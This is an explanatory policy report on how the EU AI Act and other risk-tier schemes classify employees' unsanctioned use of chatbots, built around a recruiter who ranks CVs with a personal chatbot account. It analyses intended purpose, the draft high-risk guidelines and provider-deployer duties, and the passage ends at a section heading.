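# How risk-tier schemes misclassify unsanctioned AI use at work

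## What risk tiers are and what counts as unsanctioned AI use

A risk-tier scheme is a law or company policy that sorts AI systems or their uses into levels of risk and attaches duties to each level. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Employers often keep a smaller version of their own, called a register, which lists the AI systems they know about and gives each a risk level. Both depend on somebody knowing what a system is for, but employees also use AI tools that their company hasn't approved, for unrecorded tasks.

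Suppose a recruiter has one afternoon to read eighty applications for a post. She logs in to a chatbot with her personal account, pastes in the CVs, asks for a ranking and invites the top five to interview. EU lawmakers put ranking job applicants in the strictest tier short of a ban, but she may well think of the chatbot as a slightly smarter spreadsheet, and her employer's register has no entry for this use.

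### The tiers of the AI Act

The European Commission describes four levels of risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act bans practices at the top level, which now number nine and include social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. High-risk uses are legal but carry heavy duties, including risk assessment, good-quality data, logging, detailed documentation and human oversight. The Commission gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. The third level carries transparency duties, such as making sure that people who use a chatbot know they are dealing with a machine. Everything else is minimal risk and gets no new rules. The Commission says this covers the vast majority of AI systems in use in the EU.

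Scholars disagree about whether the transparency duties form a separate risk level. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, count only three levels, following legal scholars who deny that "limited risk" is a distinct one. They have a point, since a system can be subject to both transparency and high-risk duties. The number of levels matters less for the recruiter than which one applies to her. The pyramid on the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page puts recruitment under high risk and chatbots one step down, under limited risk. Recruitment is an activity and a chatbot is a kind of software, so her use of a chatbot in recruitment fits both. The limited-risk tier also does little for the applicants, because the notice that one is talking to a machine goes to the recruiter, who already knows.

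A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is a safety component of a product such as a lift or toy, or is itself the product, where the product laws listed in Annex I of the Act already require an outside safety assessment. The second covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Point 4(a) of that annex, in the text at *AI Act Documents*, includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". But as Gasiola and colleagues explain, Article 6(3) lets a provider or deployer declassify a listed system if it poses no significant risk in its concrete application.

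Small differences in what a tool does can change its classification. In the European Commission's *Employment* guidance, a tool that scores candidates and produces a "top 5" is high-risk even if the recruiter can overrule it, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. A tool that only organises the contents of CVs into a searchable database is exempt as a narrow procedural task, and so is one that schedules interviews. A tool that checks a job advertisement for discriminatory wording falls outside the category altogether. The Commission presents these as four separate systems, but a recruiter could use a chatbot for all four tasks in one conversation.

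### Who decides what a system is for

The European Commission's web page *Article 3* reproduces the Act's definitions. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, free or for money. The provider of the recruiter's chatbot is the AI company. A *deployer* is a person or body using an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The recruiter is using a personal account for professional work, so the exception does not apply, but it is harder to say whether she or her employer is the deployer. A *general-purpose AI system*, of which chatbots are the standard example, builds on a general-purpose AI model and has "the capability to serve a variety of purposes", either directly or as part of another system.

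The most important term is *intended purpose*. Article 3(12) defines it as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the setting and conditions the provider has in mind. This purpose is found in the provider's own instructions, sales and promotional material, and technical documentation. The definition does not include what the customer actually does with the system (its *actual use*).

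*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes that intended purpose is a concept common to the EU's general framework for product rules. It suits a lift rather well because the manufacturer can state fairly completely what a lift is for, and people mostly use it for that. The AI Act also requires deployers of high-risk systems to use them only as the provider intended, but this duty does not apply to a chatbot in a lower tier.

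Article 3(13) defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use that departs from the intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", or from interaction with other systems. Despite the word "misuse", the definition doesn't require bad intent. If a provider has clearly confined its chatbot to drafting and research, the recruiter's ranking is misuse in this sense, and it is easy to foresee. If the provider instead advertises the chatbot as a hiring aid, the ranking is part of the intended purpose and the chatbot belongs in the high-risk tier, even though the recruiter types the same words and the applicants face the same risk.

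### When the high-risk rules apply

No high-risk duty under the Act binds anyone yet. The duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, which include recruitment, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, which Annex I covers. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed them to **2 December 2027** for the Annex III uses and **2 August 2028** for the Annex I products. Lawmakers said they did this because technical standards and national authorities were running late. Sources from before July 2026 are likely to give the old dates.

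The postponement covers both the classification rules and the duties that follow from them. Under a grace period, a high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. The amendment rewrites the definition of a safety component but leaves the definitions of intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse unchanged. The rules for the other tiers already apply. Eight of the nine bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. The transparency duties began in August 2026. As of December 2026, the recruiter has no high-risk duty to breach, though one can still ask how the scheme would classify her ranking.

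### Four kinds of unsanctioned use

*Unsanctioned AI use*, also known as shadow AI, is the use of an AI tool for work without the employer's approval, or of an approved tool for an unapproved task. The nickname comes from *shadow IT*, the use of hardware, software or services that the IT department hasn't approved. Definitions differ on what is missing. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) quotes one that refers to use "outside approved governance frameworks". UNSW BusinessThink's *Why boards should be nervous about the rise of “shadow AI”* lists approval, disclosure and oversight, which don't always occur together. For example, a recruiter may tell her manager that she uses a chatbot without getting approval for it. Approval is the most useful test here because an employer would normally assign a risk level at that point.

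*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on what employers can see. The researchers, at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, interviewed 32 executives and managers at 27 communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Managers' descriptions of their own workplaces are a better guide to what managers notice than to what staff do.

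In the simplest case, the **unapproved tool**, the recruiter uses a chatbot that the employer has never cleared. On a company laptop, this often leaves a trace. Interviewees described monitoring software that logs visits to public AI services and flags data uploads, and one organisation counted over 1,300 alerts from its data-loss tools in a month. The organisations tended to learn that people were using a chatbot, but much less often what they were using it for. When people use a personal phone, the organisations don't learn even that. One participant said, "we can't see it at all".

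Home-made tools are also hard to detect. Canale and Soulis point out that software inventories list installed products, so they miss a script of a few dozen lines that has no installer, and that network monitoring misses a model running locally on a laptop. Such a script may be an *AI agent*, software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often with its user's access rights. The Australian interviewees had come across no unsanctioned agents, but given these gaps in detection, that is weak evidence that there were none.

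An **approved tool on a personal account** can be harder to catch. If the employer pays for a company version of the chatbot but the recruiter uses her own login out of habit, the network log may show traffic to an approved service. This looks like compliance unless the employer's controls can tell the two kinds of login apart. The conversation stays in her private history. One Australian participant had a similar worry about pasting customer data into ChatGPT, saying "you'll have customers sitting in your history".

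When the recruiter uses an **approved tool for an unapproved task**, all the work happens on the company account, but nobody has assessed the task. An interviewee described staff using approved technology, and data they were entitled to see, "in ways that hadn't been assessed or approved". The employer may have a full log of the prompts, and someone who read it could find the ranking. The paperwork looks more complete here than in the other cases, but the register lists the tool at the risk level it was given for drafting emails or summarising meetings.

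A recruiter may start using an **AI feature inside approved software** without ever deciding to adopt it. The supplier of the firm's applicant-tracking system adds a button that suggests a ranking, and she clicks it. Participants complained to Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that "vendors were effectively turning [features] on", sometimes with the mention of AI "embedded in small text". The employer knows about the software and may have assessed it two years ago, but it may not notice the new button unless somebody reads the release notes. The term unsanctioned *use* fits this case only loosely, because an employee can reasonably suppose that whatever is inside approved software is approved too. It belongs with the other cases because it also leaves the register with a use that has not been assessed.

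These categories overlap in practice. The recruiter with the personal login is using an unapproved tool if her employer never approved the chatbot, or an approved tool on the wrong account if it did. Either way, nobody approved the task. In all four categories, the employer is more likely to know which tool is being used than what it is being used for, but the risk tiers are based on purpose.

### The argument in four premises

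From here it is a short step to the claim that tier schemes get unsanctioned use wrong, and wrong in a predictable direction. Spelled out, the argument goes:

1. Tiers follow a system's intended purpose.
2. Unsanctioned uses are missing from the record on which classification relies.
3. Some of those uses belong in a higher tier than the one the tool has, if it has one.
4. The resulting errors lean towards too low a tier.

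Each premise needs a test of its own, because each could fail while the others hold.

Article 3(12), read alone, seems to confirm that the AI Act relies on intended purpose to assign risk tiers. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a critique focused on AI agents, calls this reliance the Act's "foundational flaw". But according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), it is unsettled whether a provider can keep a system out of the high-risk tier just by choosing how to describe its use, or whether authorities may also consider what people do with it. If they may, the premise that tiers depend on intended purpose is too simple for the AI Act, and it may be wrong for schemes elsewhere, which can be settled only by reading the legal texts.

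The claim about the missing record probably needs rewording, because employers in the Australian interviews often knew about the tool and the missing information was its purpose. Research on shadow IT, which has a much longer history, can help show how far registers fail in general.

A single real case like the recruiter's would show that some unsanctioned uses belong in a higher tier, but it matters more how many do. The Australian managers mostly described drafting, summarising, looking things up and helping with code, and any sensible scheme would put much of that in the bottom tier. Surveys of what employees do and records of what has gone wrong give some evidence of how many uses belong higher.

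The direction of the errors is the hardest part to establish, and it can't be inferred from the rest. Gasiola and colleagues give one reason to expect ratings that are too low. Higher tiers carry more duties, so providers and deployers benefit from a lower one, and letting them measure the risk themselves invites what the paper calls "risk hacking". That reasoning applies to people who classify a system and have something to gain from the result, but nobody classified the recruiter's ranking. Ratings can also be too high. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a chatbot that its maker presents as suitable for almost any purpose would count as high-risk, even when an employee uses it only to tidy up an email. Ratings that are too low might still be more common than ratings that are too high, or they might be rarer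 but do more harm, and each finding would need different evidence.

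## What each scheme classifies: stated purpose, actual use or decision

The argument's first premise is that a system's tier depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 confirm this almost word for word for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include recruitment. But under the draft's rule for general-purpose systems, ordinary chatbots could be high-risk before any employee uses them, which is roughly the opposite of the predicted error. The premise fits less well with several schemes outside the EU that start from the decision an AI system feeds into.

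### How a system becomes high-risk through Annex III

Under the draft, the company behind the recruiter's chatbot would first check that its product is an AI system as the Act defines it, which is quick for a chatbot. It would then write a description of what the product is for, which the European Commission wants to cover the system's functions and the contexts the company has in mind, "leaving no ambiguity regarding its scope and its intended use".

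Next, the company compares its description with Annex III. The annex lists specific use cases under eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement, and only those use cases count unless the Commission formally amends the list. A tool for personnel departments that matches none of them isn't high-risk by this route, however much damage it could do. If the tool does match one, the company can still try to claim the Article 6(3) exemption.

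In paragraph 77 of the draft, the Commission says that a system whose intended purpose leaves out every listed use "cannot be classified as high-risk" under Article 6(2). It notes that the annex entries on remote biometric identification and emergency calls are worded differently, but neither has much to do with office chatbots. Paragraph 70 is weaker support for premise 1. There the Commission calls the presence of a listed use in the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of high-risk status, but it is answering providers who hope that a human sign-off will lower the tier, so it would be a stretch to treat the phrase as a ruling on what employees do with chatbots.

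Under paragraph 78, the provider has to assess the intended use before it puts the system on the EU market or into service. A CV-ranking tool is therefore high-risk even if it has no customers yet. A chatbot used to rank thousands of applicants a day is not high-risk, as long as its provider has properly ruled that use out.

The Commission tries to stop providers from gaming the descriptions. Under paragraph 75, a provider can't split a ranking tool into harmless-looking modules, one to extract qualifications and another to compare them, and have each assessed alone. If the joint output materially influences a decision about a person, the modules count as one system. The same goes for AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, but that purpose must still be intended.

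The guidelines may still change, and they aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. In September the software industry was still asking for changes to the draft. The guide also says national authorities will start from the Commission's reading, so a company that classifies its system differently will need well-argued documentation.

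### Paragraph 12 and the all-purpose chatbot

This procedure is hard to apply to chatbots because their makers don't have a single use in mind. The Commission knew this well before it published the draft. Inside Global Tech's *The European Commission Opens Public Consultation on High-Risk AI Systems* (2025) lists the "interplay" of intended purpose with general-purpose AI among the questions the Commission put to the public in June 2025.

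In paragraph 12, the European Commission addresses systems that a provider presents as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions". If the provider neither narrows the system's scope nor rules out high-risk uses throughout its materials, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. The draft stresses high-risk uses that the system is able to perform and that one could reasonably expect from its abilities. The relevant materials include the instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documentation.

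A chatbot can plainly rank CVs, and anyone can foresee that recruiters will ask it to. If its maker advertises it as an assistant for any task without excluding recruitment, the draft treats recruitment as an intended purpose and classifies the chatbot as high-risk. A recruiter's CV ranking therefore gets the right tier even if she declares nothing and neither her employer nor the AI company knows about it. Premise 1 still holds, since the classification depends on intended purpose, but the conclusion that the law rates her use too low no longer follows.

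The drawback is that the law now rates nearly everything else the chatbot does too high, because the tier attaches to the system and not to the conversation. The provider would owe the full set of high-risk duties for a product with no particular task, and some of those duties hardly make sense for such a product. *Regulating AI Agents*, by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, points out that the Act's accuracy requirement presupposes a standard for what counts as correct, and gives the example of an agent allocating scarce housing assistance, where no single answer is correct. A general assistant has the same problem in many of its uses.

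The law firm Hogan Lovells calls the rule "a very significant expansion" that could subject both providers and deployers of chatbots and agents to the high-risk requirements. An employer that bought chatbot licences for writing up minutes might then become the deployer of a high-risk system. It would have little technical guidance, because the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

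In paragraph 10 the Commission repeats that reasonably foreseeable misuse is, by definition, outside the intended purpose, yet in paragraph 12 foreseeability helps to bring uses within it. The two paragraphs are compatible if foreseeable uses of an all-purpose chatbot fall within its intended purpose until the provider excludes them, and count as misuse after that.

### What an exclusion in the usage policy does

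Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not stop a system from being high-risk if its advertising shows a personnel manager shortlisting candidates. The Commission wants limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials". Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published* accordingly suggests that providers of broadly applicable systems may want to revisit their sales materials as well as their terms of use. Such changes could be difficult for providers, because many of them openly market general-purpose tools for personnel work, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which touch Annex III, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026).

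A provider that does remove high-risk uses from its materials, however, is no longer in the high-risk tier. Paragraph 12 is about how the provider describes and promotes the system, so a chatbot could satisfy it while still ranking any CVs a user pastes in. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) warns that contractual carve-outs need "coherent operational substance", which sounds as if the chatbot would have to refuse to rank CVs, but paragraph 12 doesn't require that.

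So the problem recurs with the chatbots whose makers are most careful with their paperwork. The recruiter, who has probably never read the usage policy, is now misusing a system that isn't high-risk, but her applicants are ranked the same way as before.

Exclusions also appeal to providers because they can remove a duty to help other companies comply. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that, under the amended Article 25(2), a company that turns somebody else's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must then help it comply, including by supplying technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system into a high-risk one. A firm that starts using a chatbot for hiring could therefore get no help if the chatbot's provider has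 clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

The draft's chapter on elections excludes systems on a different basis. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* quotes a passage under which a system must aim at electoral influence, "not merely be incidentally capable of it". The Commission's examples of excluded systems include general-purpose AI with sufficient safeguards against influencing elections. Safeguards change what a system does for its users, which a usage policy may not do. If the Commission applied the same test to recruitment, a provider would have to build safeguards into the ranking itself, and applicants could learn more about their actual risk from the tier.

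### How lawyers, industry and scholars read the draft

The law firms broadly agree on what paragraph 12 means but disagree about how broadly the guidelines as a whole apply the high-risk regime. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) concludes from more than 130 pages of examples that the Commission intends to apply it broadly. William Fry thinks the Commission has resisted pressure to do so. The two firms may be drawing on different chapters, since William Fry's main example of restraint is smart-home appliances, which come under the product rules in Annex I. William Fry, too, expects disclaimers to fail for general-purpose systems.

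DLA Piper seems right that paragraph 12 effectively presumes broadly marketed tools to have high-risk purposes. The firm's claim that the *user* of a general-purpose system defines the intended purpose "in the regulatory sense" is harder to accept, because Article 3(12) gives that role to the provider. The firm relies on Article 25, under which a user can take on a provider's obligations, but this doesn't mean that every user defines the system's original purpose.

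The firm also reads the recruitment chapter as a test of a tool's impact where people use it, "rather than the system's stated purpose or positioning". If that reading is right, premise 1 would be wrong for the case that opened this report. But the European Commission writes in paragraph 71 that even the exemption from high-risk status depends on the tasks a system is *intended* to perform. Influence on the hiring decision matters a great deal under the draft, but the provider has to assess the influence that the system's intended use would have.

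The strongest opposition comes from the software industry. BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) argues that paragraph 12 turns a test of purpose into a test of capability. The trade group reasons that a general-purpose system can do many things and that no provider can technically block every foreseeable high-risk use. BSA would leave responsibility with whoever puts the system to the high-risk use, as Article 25 already does.

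BSA is right that capability now affects classification, but it overstates what providers would have to do. It describes a system as high-risk unless the provider "consistently prevents every such use", whereas paragraph 12 only requires the provider to consistently limit or exclude such uses in its materials. BSA's proposed remedy is also strange, because deleting the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses would leave in place the rule that a broadly presented system counts as high-risk. That rule is in the sentence before, and the one BSA wants to delete only elaborates on it, beginning "This will be the case, in particular".

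Civil society groups have worried more about gaps. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* summarises the response of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, which notes that general-purpose AI may become high-risk in deployment even if the original provider never intended it. The group wants the Commission to specify when a deployer who changes the purpose takes on the provider's duties. It also objects to examples in the draft that seem to let human oversight lower the risk tier, since people may rely too heavily on a machine's output while formally making the decision themselves. The recruiter who interviews the chatbot's top five candidates may be doing this.

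Paragraph 12 resembles a proposal that the Council, which represents the member states, made during negotiations over the Act. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) describes the proposal, which would have applied the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI that "may" serve a high-risk use. A provider could avoid these requirements by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in good faith, but only if it had no reason to believe that anyone might misuse the system. Lawmakers eventually wrote a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which regulates them according to their capabilities, according to the European Parliament briefing. The Commission's draft has no equivalent of the Council's condition about expected misuse. For unsanctioned use, that condition would have mattered more than the exclusion, because a chatbot company today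 could hardly claim it had no reason to expect misuse.

Kretschmer and colleagues have a more basic objection to purpose-based tiers. They argue that the EU borrowed its method from product safety, where regulators work backward from a possible harm to its causes, and that this method suits a versatile technology badly because it has so many possible harms. They would focus on inputs, especially data, and rely on liability when something goes wrong. With liability, nobody needs to guess a chatbot's purpose in advance, but it is less useful to a rejected applicant who never learns that a chatbot ranked her.

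Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt object to the assumption that a system's boundary can be drawn at deployment and its risks will then stay much the same. They welcome the draft guidelines as "much-needed clarity" on intended use, but clarity about the provider's documents doesn't make a system's later uses more predictable.

Gasiola and colleagues show how the assessment can go wrong even after somebody has identified the use. A provider or deployer that estimates probability from past observations has a reason to collect little data, because it will assign a probability of zero to any harm it has never observed. An employer with no record of its staff's private chatbot accounts would, by this method, estimate the probability of harm from them as zero. The estimate also depends on which event is assessed. The chance that one chatbot conversation harms someone may be tiny, while the chance that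 at least one conversation does so over a year is much larger.

### Schemes that start from the decision

Other governments' definitions depend less on what the provider intended. The closest contrast is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 to govern US federal agencies' own use of AI. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to employment. If the recruiter worked for a federal agency and let a chatbot's ranking decide whom to interview, that use would probably count as high-impact, whatever the chatbot maker's usage policy said. If she also read the CVs, the classification would depend on how much the ranking influenced her decision.

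Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, has a similar structure but covers private companies. A system is high-risk if, "when deployed", it makes a consequential decision, such as an employment decision, or is a substantial factor in making one. The bill exempts chatbots that answer questions under an accepted-use policy against discriminatory or harmful content, but a chatbot loses the exemption if it in fact becomes a substantial factor in a consequential decision, such as whom to hire. The legislature postponed the law in 2025 and went on debating a rewrite, so the 2024 wording is useful as an example of a trigger based on a system's role in decisions, but it may not match what Colorado employers must do today.

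Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for systems that make or support administrative decisions. Officials answer questions about the project, the decision, the data and the people affected, and the score puts the system in one of four impact levels. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines high-impact AI by its potential effect on life, safety or basic rights in listed fields, which include hiring and loan screening. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, has no fixed tiers. Organisations that choose to follow it begin with a "map" step, where they document a system's intended purposes and the setting where they expect to use it. They then set their own priorities.

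| Scheme | What is classified | Who classifies | When | From what information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III | The system, by its intended purpose | The provider, under the supervision of national authorities | Before the system goes on the market or into service | The provider's instructions, marketing and technical documents |
| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | A use, by the role of the AI's output in a decision or action | The federal agency | Before use, with a later deadline for uses already under way | The agency's knowledge of the use and its effects |
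| Colorado SB 24-205, 2024 text | A deployed system, by its role in a consequential decision | The developer and the deploying company | Around deployment, with regular reviews | The developer's documents and the company's own assessment |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | A system that makes or supports an administrative decision | The federal department | During design and again before launch | The department's answers to a questionnaire |
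| South Korea's AI Basic Act | A system, by its field of use and potential effect | The AI business, which can ask the ministry to confirm | Before it offers the product or service | The business's own review |
| NIST's framework (voluntary) | A system in its expected context | The organisation that follows the framework | At the start, with updates | Documented purposes, users, settings and possible impacts |

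### Who has to declare the use

Premise 1 fits the Annex III route of the AI Act. It roughly fits the South Korean law, under which the business reviews its product in advance but considers the field of use and the likely effect as well as its own intentions. NIST's framework also starts from intended purposes, though an organisation can add what it learns later. The premise does not fit the US federal and Colorado definitions, which depend on what the output does in a decision. Canada's questionnaire is also about decisions, but officials complete it for a planned system, so the result depends on how well they foresee the use.

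Schemes based on actual use could still miss the recruiter. A federal agency can't assess a ranking it doesn't know about, and a Canadian department won't complete a questionnaire for a chatbot that an official opened in a private browser window. In practice, all these schemes need someone to describe the use before anyone can give it a tier. Paragraph 12 is a partial exception because it lets the law presume the use without a description, but only by presuming it for everyone.

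A more accurate version of premise 1 is therefore that tiers follow a *description* of use, which may come from the provider, the employer or an official filling in a form. The schemes still differ once an undeclared use comes to light. Under a definition like the US federal one, an auditor who found the recruiter's chat history could conclude that her use had been high-impact and that her agency had missed it. Under Annex III, if the chatbot's provider had properly excluded hiring, the auditor would find that the provider had classified its system correctly, and would have to use Article 25 to determine whether anyone had taken on responsibility for the ranking.

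## When an employee uses a general chatbot for a high-risk task

Under Article 25(1)(c) of the AI Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The rule covers deployers and other third parties, so it could in principle reach the recruiter's employer or even the recruiter herself. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission only restated the rule and said that separate guidelines on Article 25 were in preparation.

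Article 25(1)(c) applies only to systems that aren't already high-risk. If paragraph 12 of the draft already makes the chatbot high-risk, the recruiter's employer would be at most a deployer, with much lighter duties than a provider. The article matters when the chatbot's maker has properly ruled out its use in recruitment. Oddly, customers of the most careful chatbot companies could therefore end up with the heaviest duties.

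### Can a prompt change the intended purpose?

The wording of the Act gives a fairly strong reason to think the recruiter hasn't changed the chatbot's intended purpose. Article 3(12) ties that purpose to what the provider intends and to the provider's own documents, which she has gone against but not rewritten. The Act's term for this is misuse, and the term would be largely redundant if every misuse changed the intended purpose. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), which explains the Act to companies, similarly classes a company as a deployer if it licenses a chatbot and uses it internally, without modifying it or marketing it under its own name.

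Taken strictly, though, this reading would mean that only the original provider could change a system's purpose, and Article 25(1)(c) is about other people doing so. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, says that the decision to deploy a system in a high-risk area triggers the rule, even if the software stays the same. The law firm Freshfields' guide *EU AI Act unpacked #22* (2025) includes an employer that uses a third party's chatbot for recruitment among its scenarios for the shift from deployer to provider, though it doesn't spell out the result. DLA Piper's view that the user sets the purpose of a general-purpose tool also implies that using one for a high-risk task can trigger the rule.

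In another of Freshfields' scenarios, an assistant answers employees' questions about company policies. An employer that gives a third party's chatbot the policies and some instructions, then launches it under its own name, could be a provider. If it only adds its data and doesn't rebrand the chatbot, it probably remains a deployer. The recruiter with eighty CVs is also only giving a chatbot documents, but ranking applicants is on the Annex III list, unlike answering questions about holiday allowance.

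One way to reconcile the two readings is to treat a system's purpose as something an organisation gives it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a company can be the provider of a tool it never sells. But putting a tool into service normally involves a step that someone could describe and date, such as configuring an assistant or telling a team to use it. An afternoon of prompts hardly counts as such a step. If the recruiter saves her prompt and four colleagues adopt it as their team's way of drawing up shortlists, there is a much stronger case that the chatbot's purpose has changed, even though the software is the same.

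Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024), in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, found it unclear which further rules apply to a general-purpose system that deployers can use directly for a high-risk purpose. They noted that the Act refers partly to what a system can do and partly to the objectives its provider sets, which may differ from the deployer's. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) still reports ambiguity about when someone who modifies a system becomes its provider.

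### The recruiting tool and the office assistant

Schnurr's paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, has the most useful examples. CERRE's members include regulators and companies, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported or contributed to the paper's series. The views are Schnurr's own, but some of these companies would benefit from a narrow reading of the high-risk rules.

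In one example, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the model a job description and a batch of CVs with a carefully written prompt template, and returns a ranked shortlist with a justification for each candidate. Schnurr considers it clear that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c).

In the other example, a company licenses the same system as a general assistant for all its employees, including the HR department. HR staff still screen and rank candidates themselves, but they may use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts. Some also have it compare candidates systematically by skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it "less clear" whether this is close enough to a high-risk purpose to make the company a provider. He has the same doubt about university teachers who use an assistant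 to write exam questions and sample solutions, then mark the students' answers by hand.

Summaries and comparisons should probably be treated separately. According to DLA Piper, the Commission's draft treats a system as more likely to be high-risk if it produces an output for each individual, contributes to the substance of a decision and operates in the same context as that decision. A chatbot that produces a table comparing twelve applicants by experience and degree does all three. A summary of one long CV is also about an individual, but it may do little more than save reading time. That depends largely on what the summary leaves out, which the person relying on it may never notice.

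The recruiter's case falls between Schnurr's examples. Her chatbot produces a ranked list, as the purpose-built tool does, and she relies on it to choose whom to interview. Yet her employer didn't build or configure anything, or decide to use AI in hiring. Her case belongs with the recruiting tool if classification depends on the effect on applicants, but with the office assistant if only a company's deliberate decision can change a system's purpose.

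Schnurr asks for guidance on systems that gradually come to support high-risk purposes "through the everyday actions of a deployer's staff", without anyone deciding to deploy them that way.

### Setting the threshold

A change of purpose is easier to judge when someone has assessed the original purpose. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a high-risk system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department later reconfigures it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. An expert can compare the new use with the original conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. If the changes weren't foreseen in that assessment, they probably amount to a "substantial modification", which requires a new one. A general chatbot outside the high-risk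 tier has no conformity assessment to use for this comparison.

So regulators have to choose a threshold without a baseline. If any noticeable contribution to a hiring decision is enough, nearly every company with an AI office assistant and an HR department risks becoming a provider, because sooner or later somebody will ask the assistant to compare two candidates. Schnurr thinks a low threshold could undermine the Act's proportionate approach, since general-purpose systems are made for many different uses. A low threshold would also do little for applicants if it gave thousands of employers duties they could not realistically carry out.

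If only purpose-built tools counted as high-risk, a recruiter could use a chatbot to rank eighty applicants every week for a year, with the same saved prompt, and the system would never become high-risk. A company might even prefer this to buying recruitment software, because the software comes with a conformity assessment and the chatbot doesn't. Just as many people would be affected, and the ranking might well be worse.

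An intermediate threshold could depend on whether the use is repeated, how many people it affects and whether colleagues share a method. Schnurr suggests a similar approach for updates to systems that are already high-risk, with a periodic check on whether many small changes have added up to a substantial one. Applied to office chatbots, such a check would cover the weekly ranking but not the occasional CV summary. But it would require a record of what staff had been doing, which is missing when the use is unsanctioned.

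### Whose authority the recruiter works under

A deployer uses an AI system "under its authority", and lawyers disagree about what this means for an employer that never approved the tool. Freshfields considers employees who use free tools in a browser, such as a translation service. An employer that merely allows or tolerates this arguably lacks the authority to be a deployer, although tools that are integral to the employees' work or the company's operations suggest that it is one. These considerations conflict in the recruiter's case, because her employer didn't even tolerate her ranking, yet the ranking determined whom the company interviewed.

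Fischer (2025), in *Who is a deployer within the meaning of the European AI Regulation*, takes authority to mean a certain degree of control over the system. A customer who puts questions to a bank's chatbot isn't a deployer because the bank controls how it answers. By this test, an employer has little claim to authority over a chatbot that an employee opens in a private account. But applied strictly, the test also excludes the recruiter, since she doesn't control how the chatbot answers. That can't be quite right, because the Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, and the exemption would be largely pointless if ordinary users could never be deployers.

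At the other extreme, Williams writes in *Shadow AI is a security problem* that any organisation whose employees use AI systems has obligations as a deployer, whether or not it approved them. Williams, who runs the security company BlackFog, gives no argument for this. He also says companies need interaction logs to satisfy Articles 12 and 13 of the Act, but these articles set requirements for high-risk systems and don't apply to hiring tools until December 2027.

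There is still a good argument for holding the employer responsible. Companies act through their staff, and the recruiter was doing her job for her employer's benefit. If a ban were enough to put the use outside the employer's authority, any employer could avoid being a deployer by adding one sentence to its staff handbook, and the employers that checked least would be the safest. But if an employer has banned the use, blocked the website and trained its staff, it seems strange to say that a conversation on the recruiter's own phone took place under its authority.

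The type of account probably matters more than the ban. If the recruiter uses the company's licence, her employer controls the settings, the access rights and usually the logs, so it has authority over the system even if it never approved the task. If she uses a private account, her employer has authority only over her, and the phrase in the Act doesn't make clear whether this is enough.

### Who ends up with the duties

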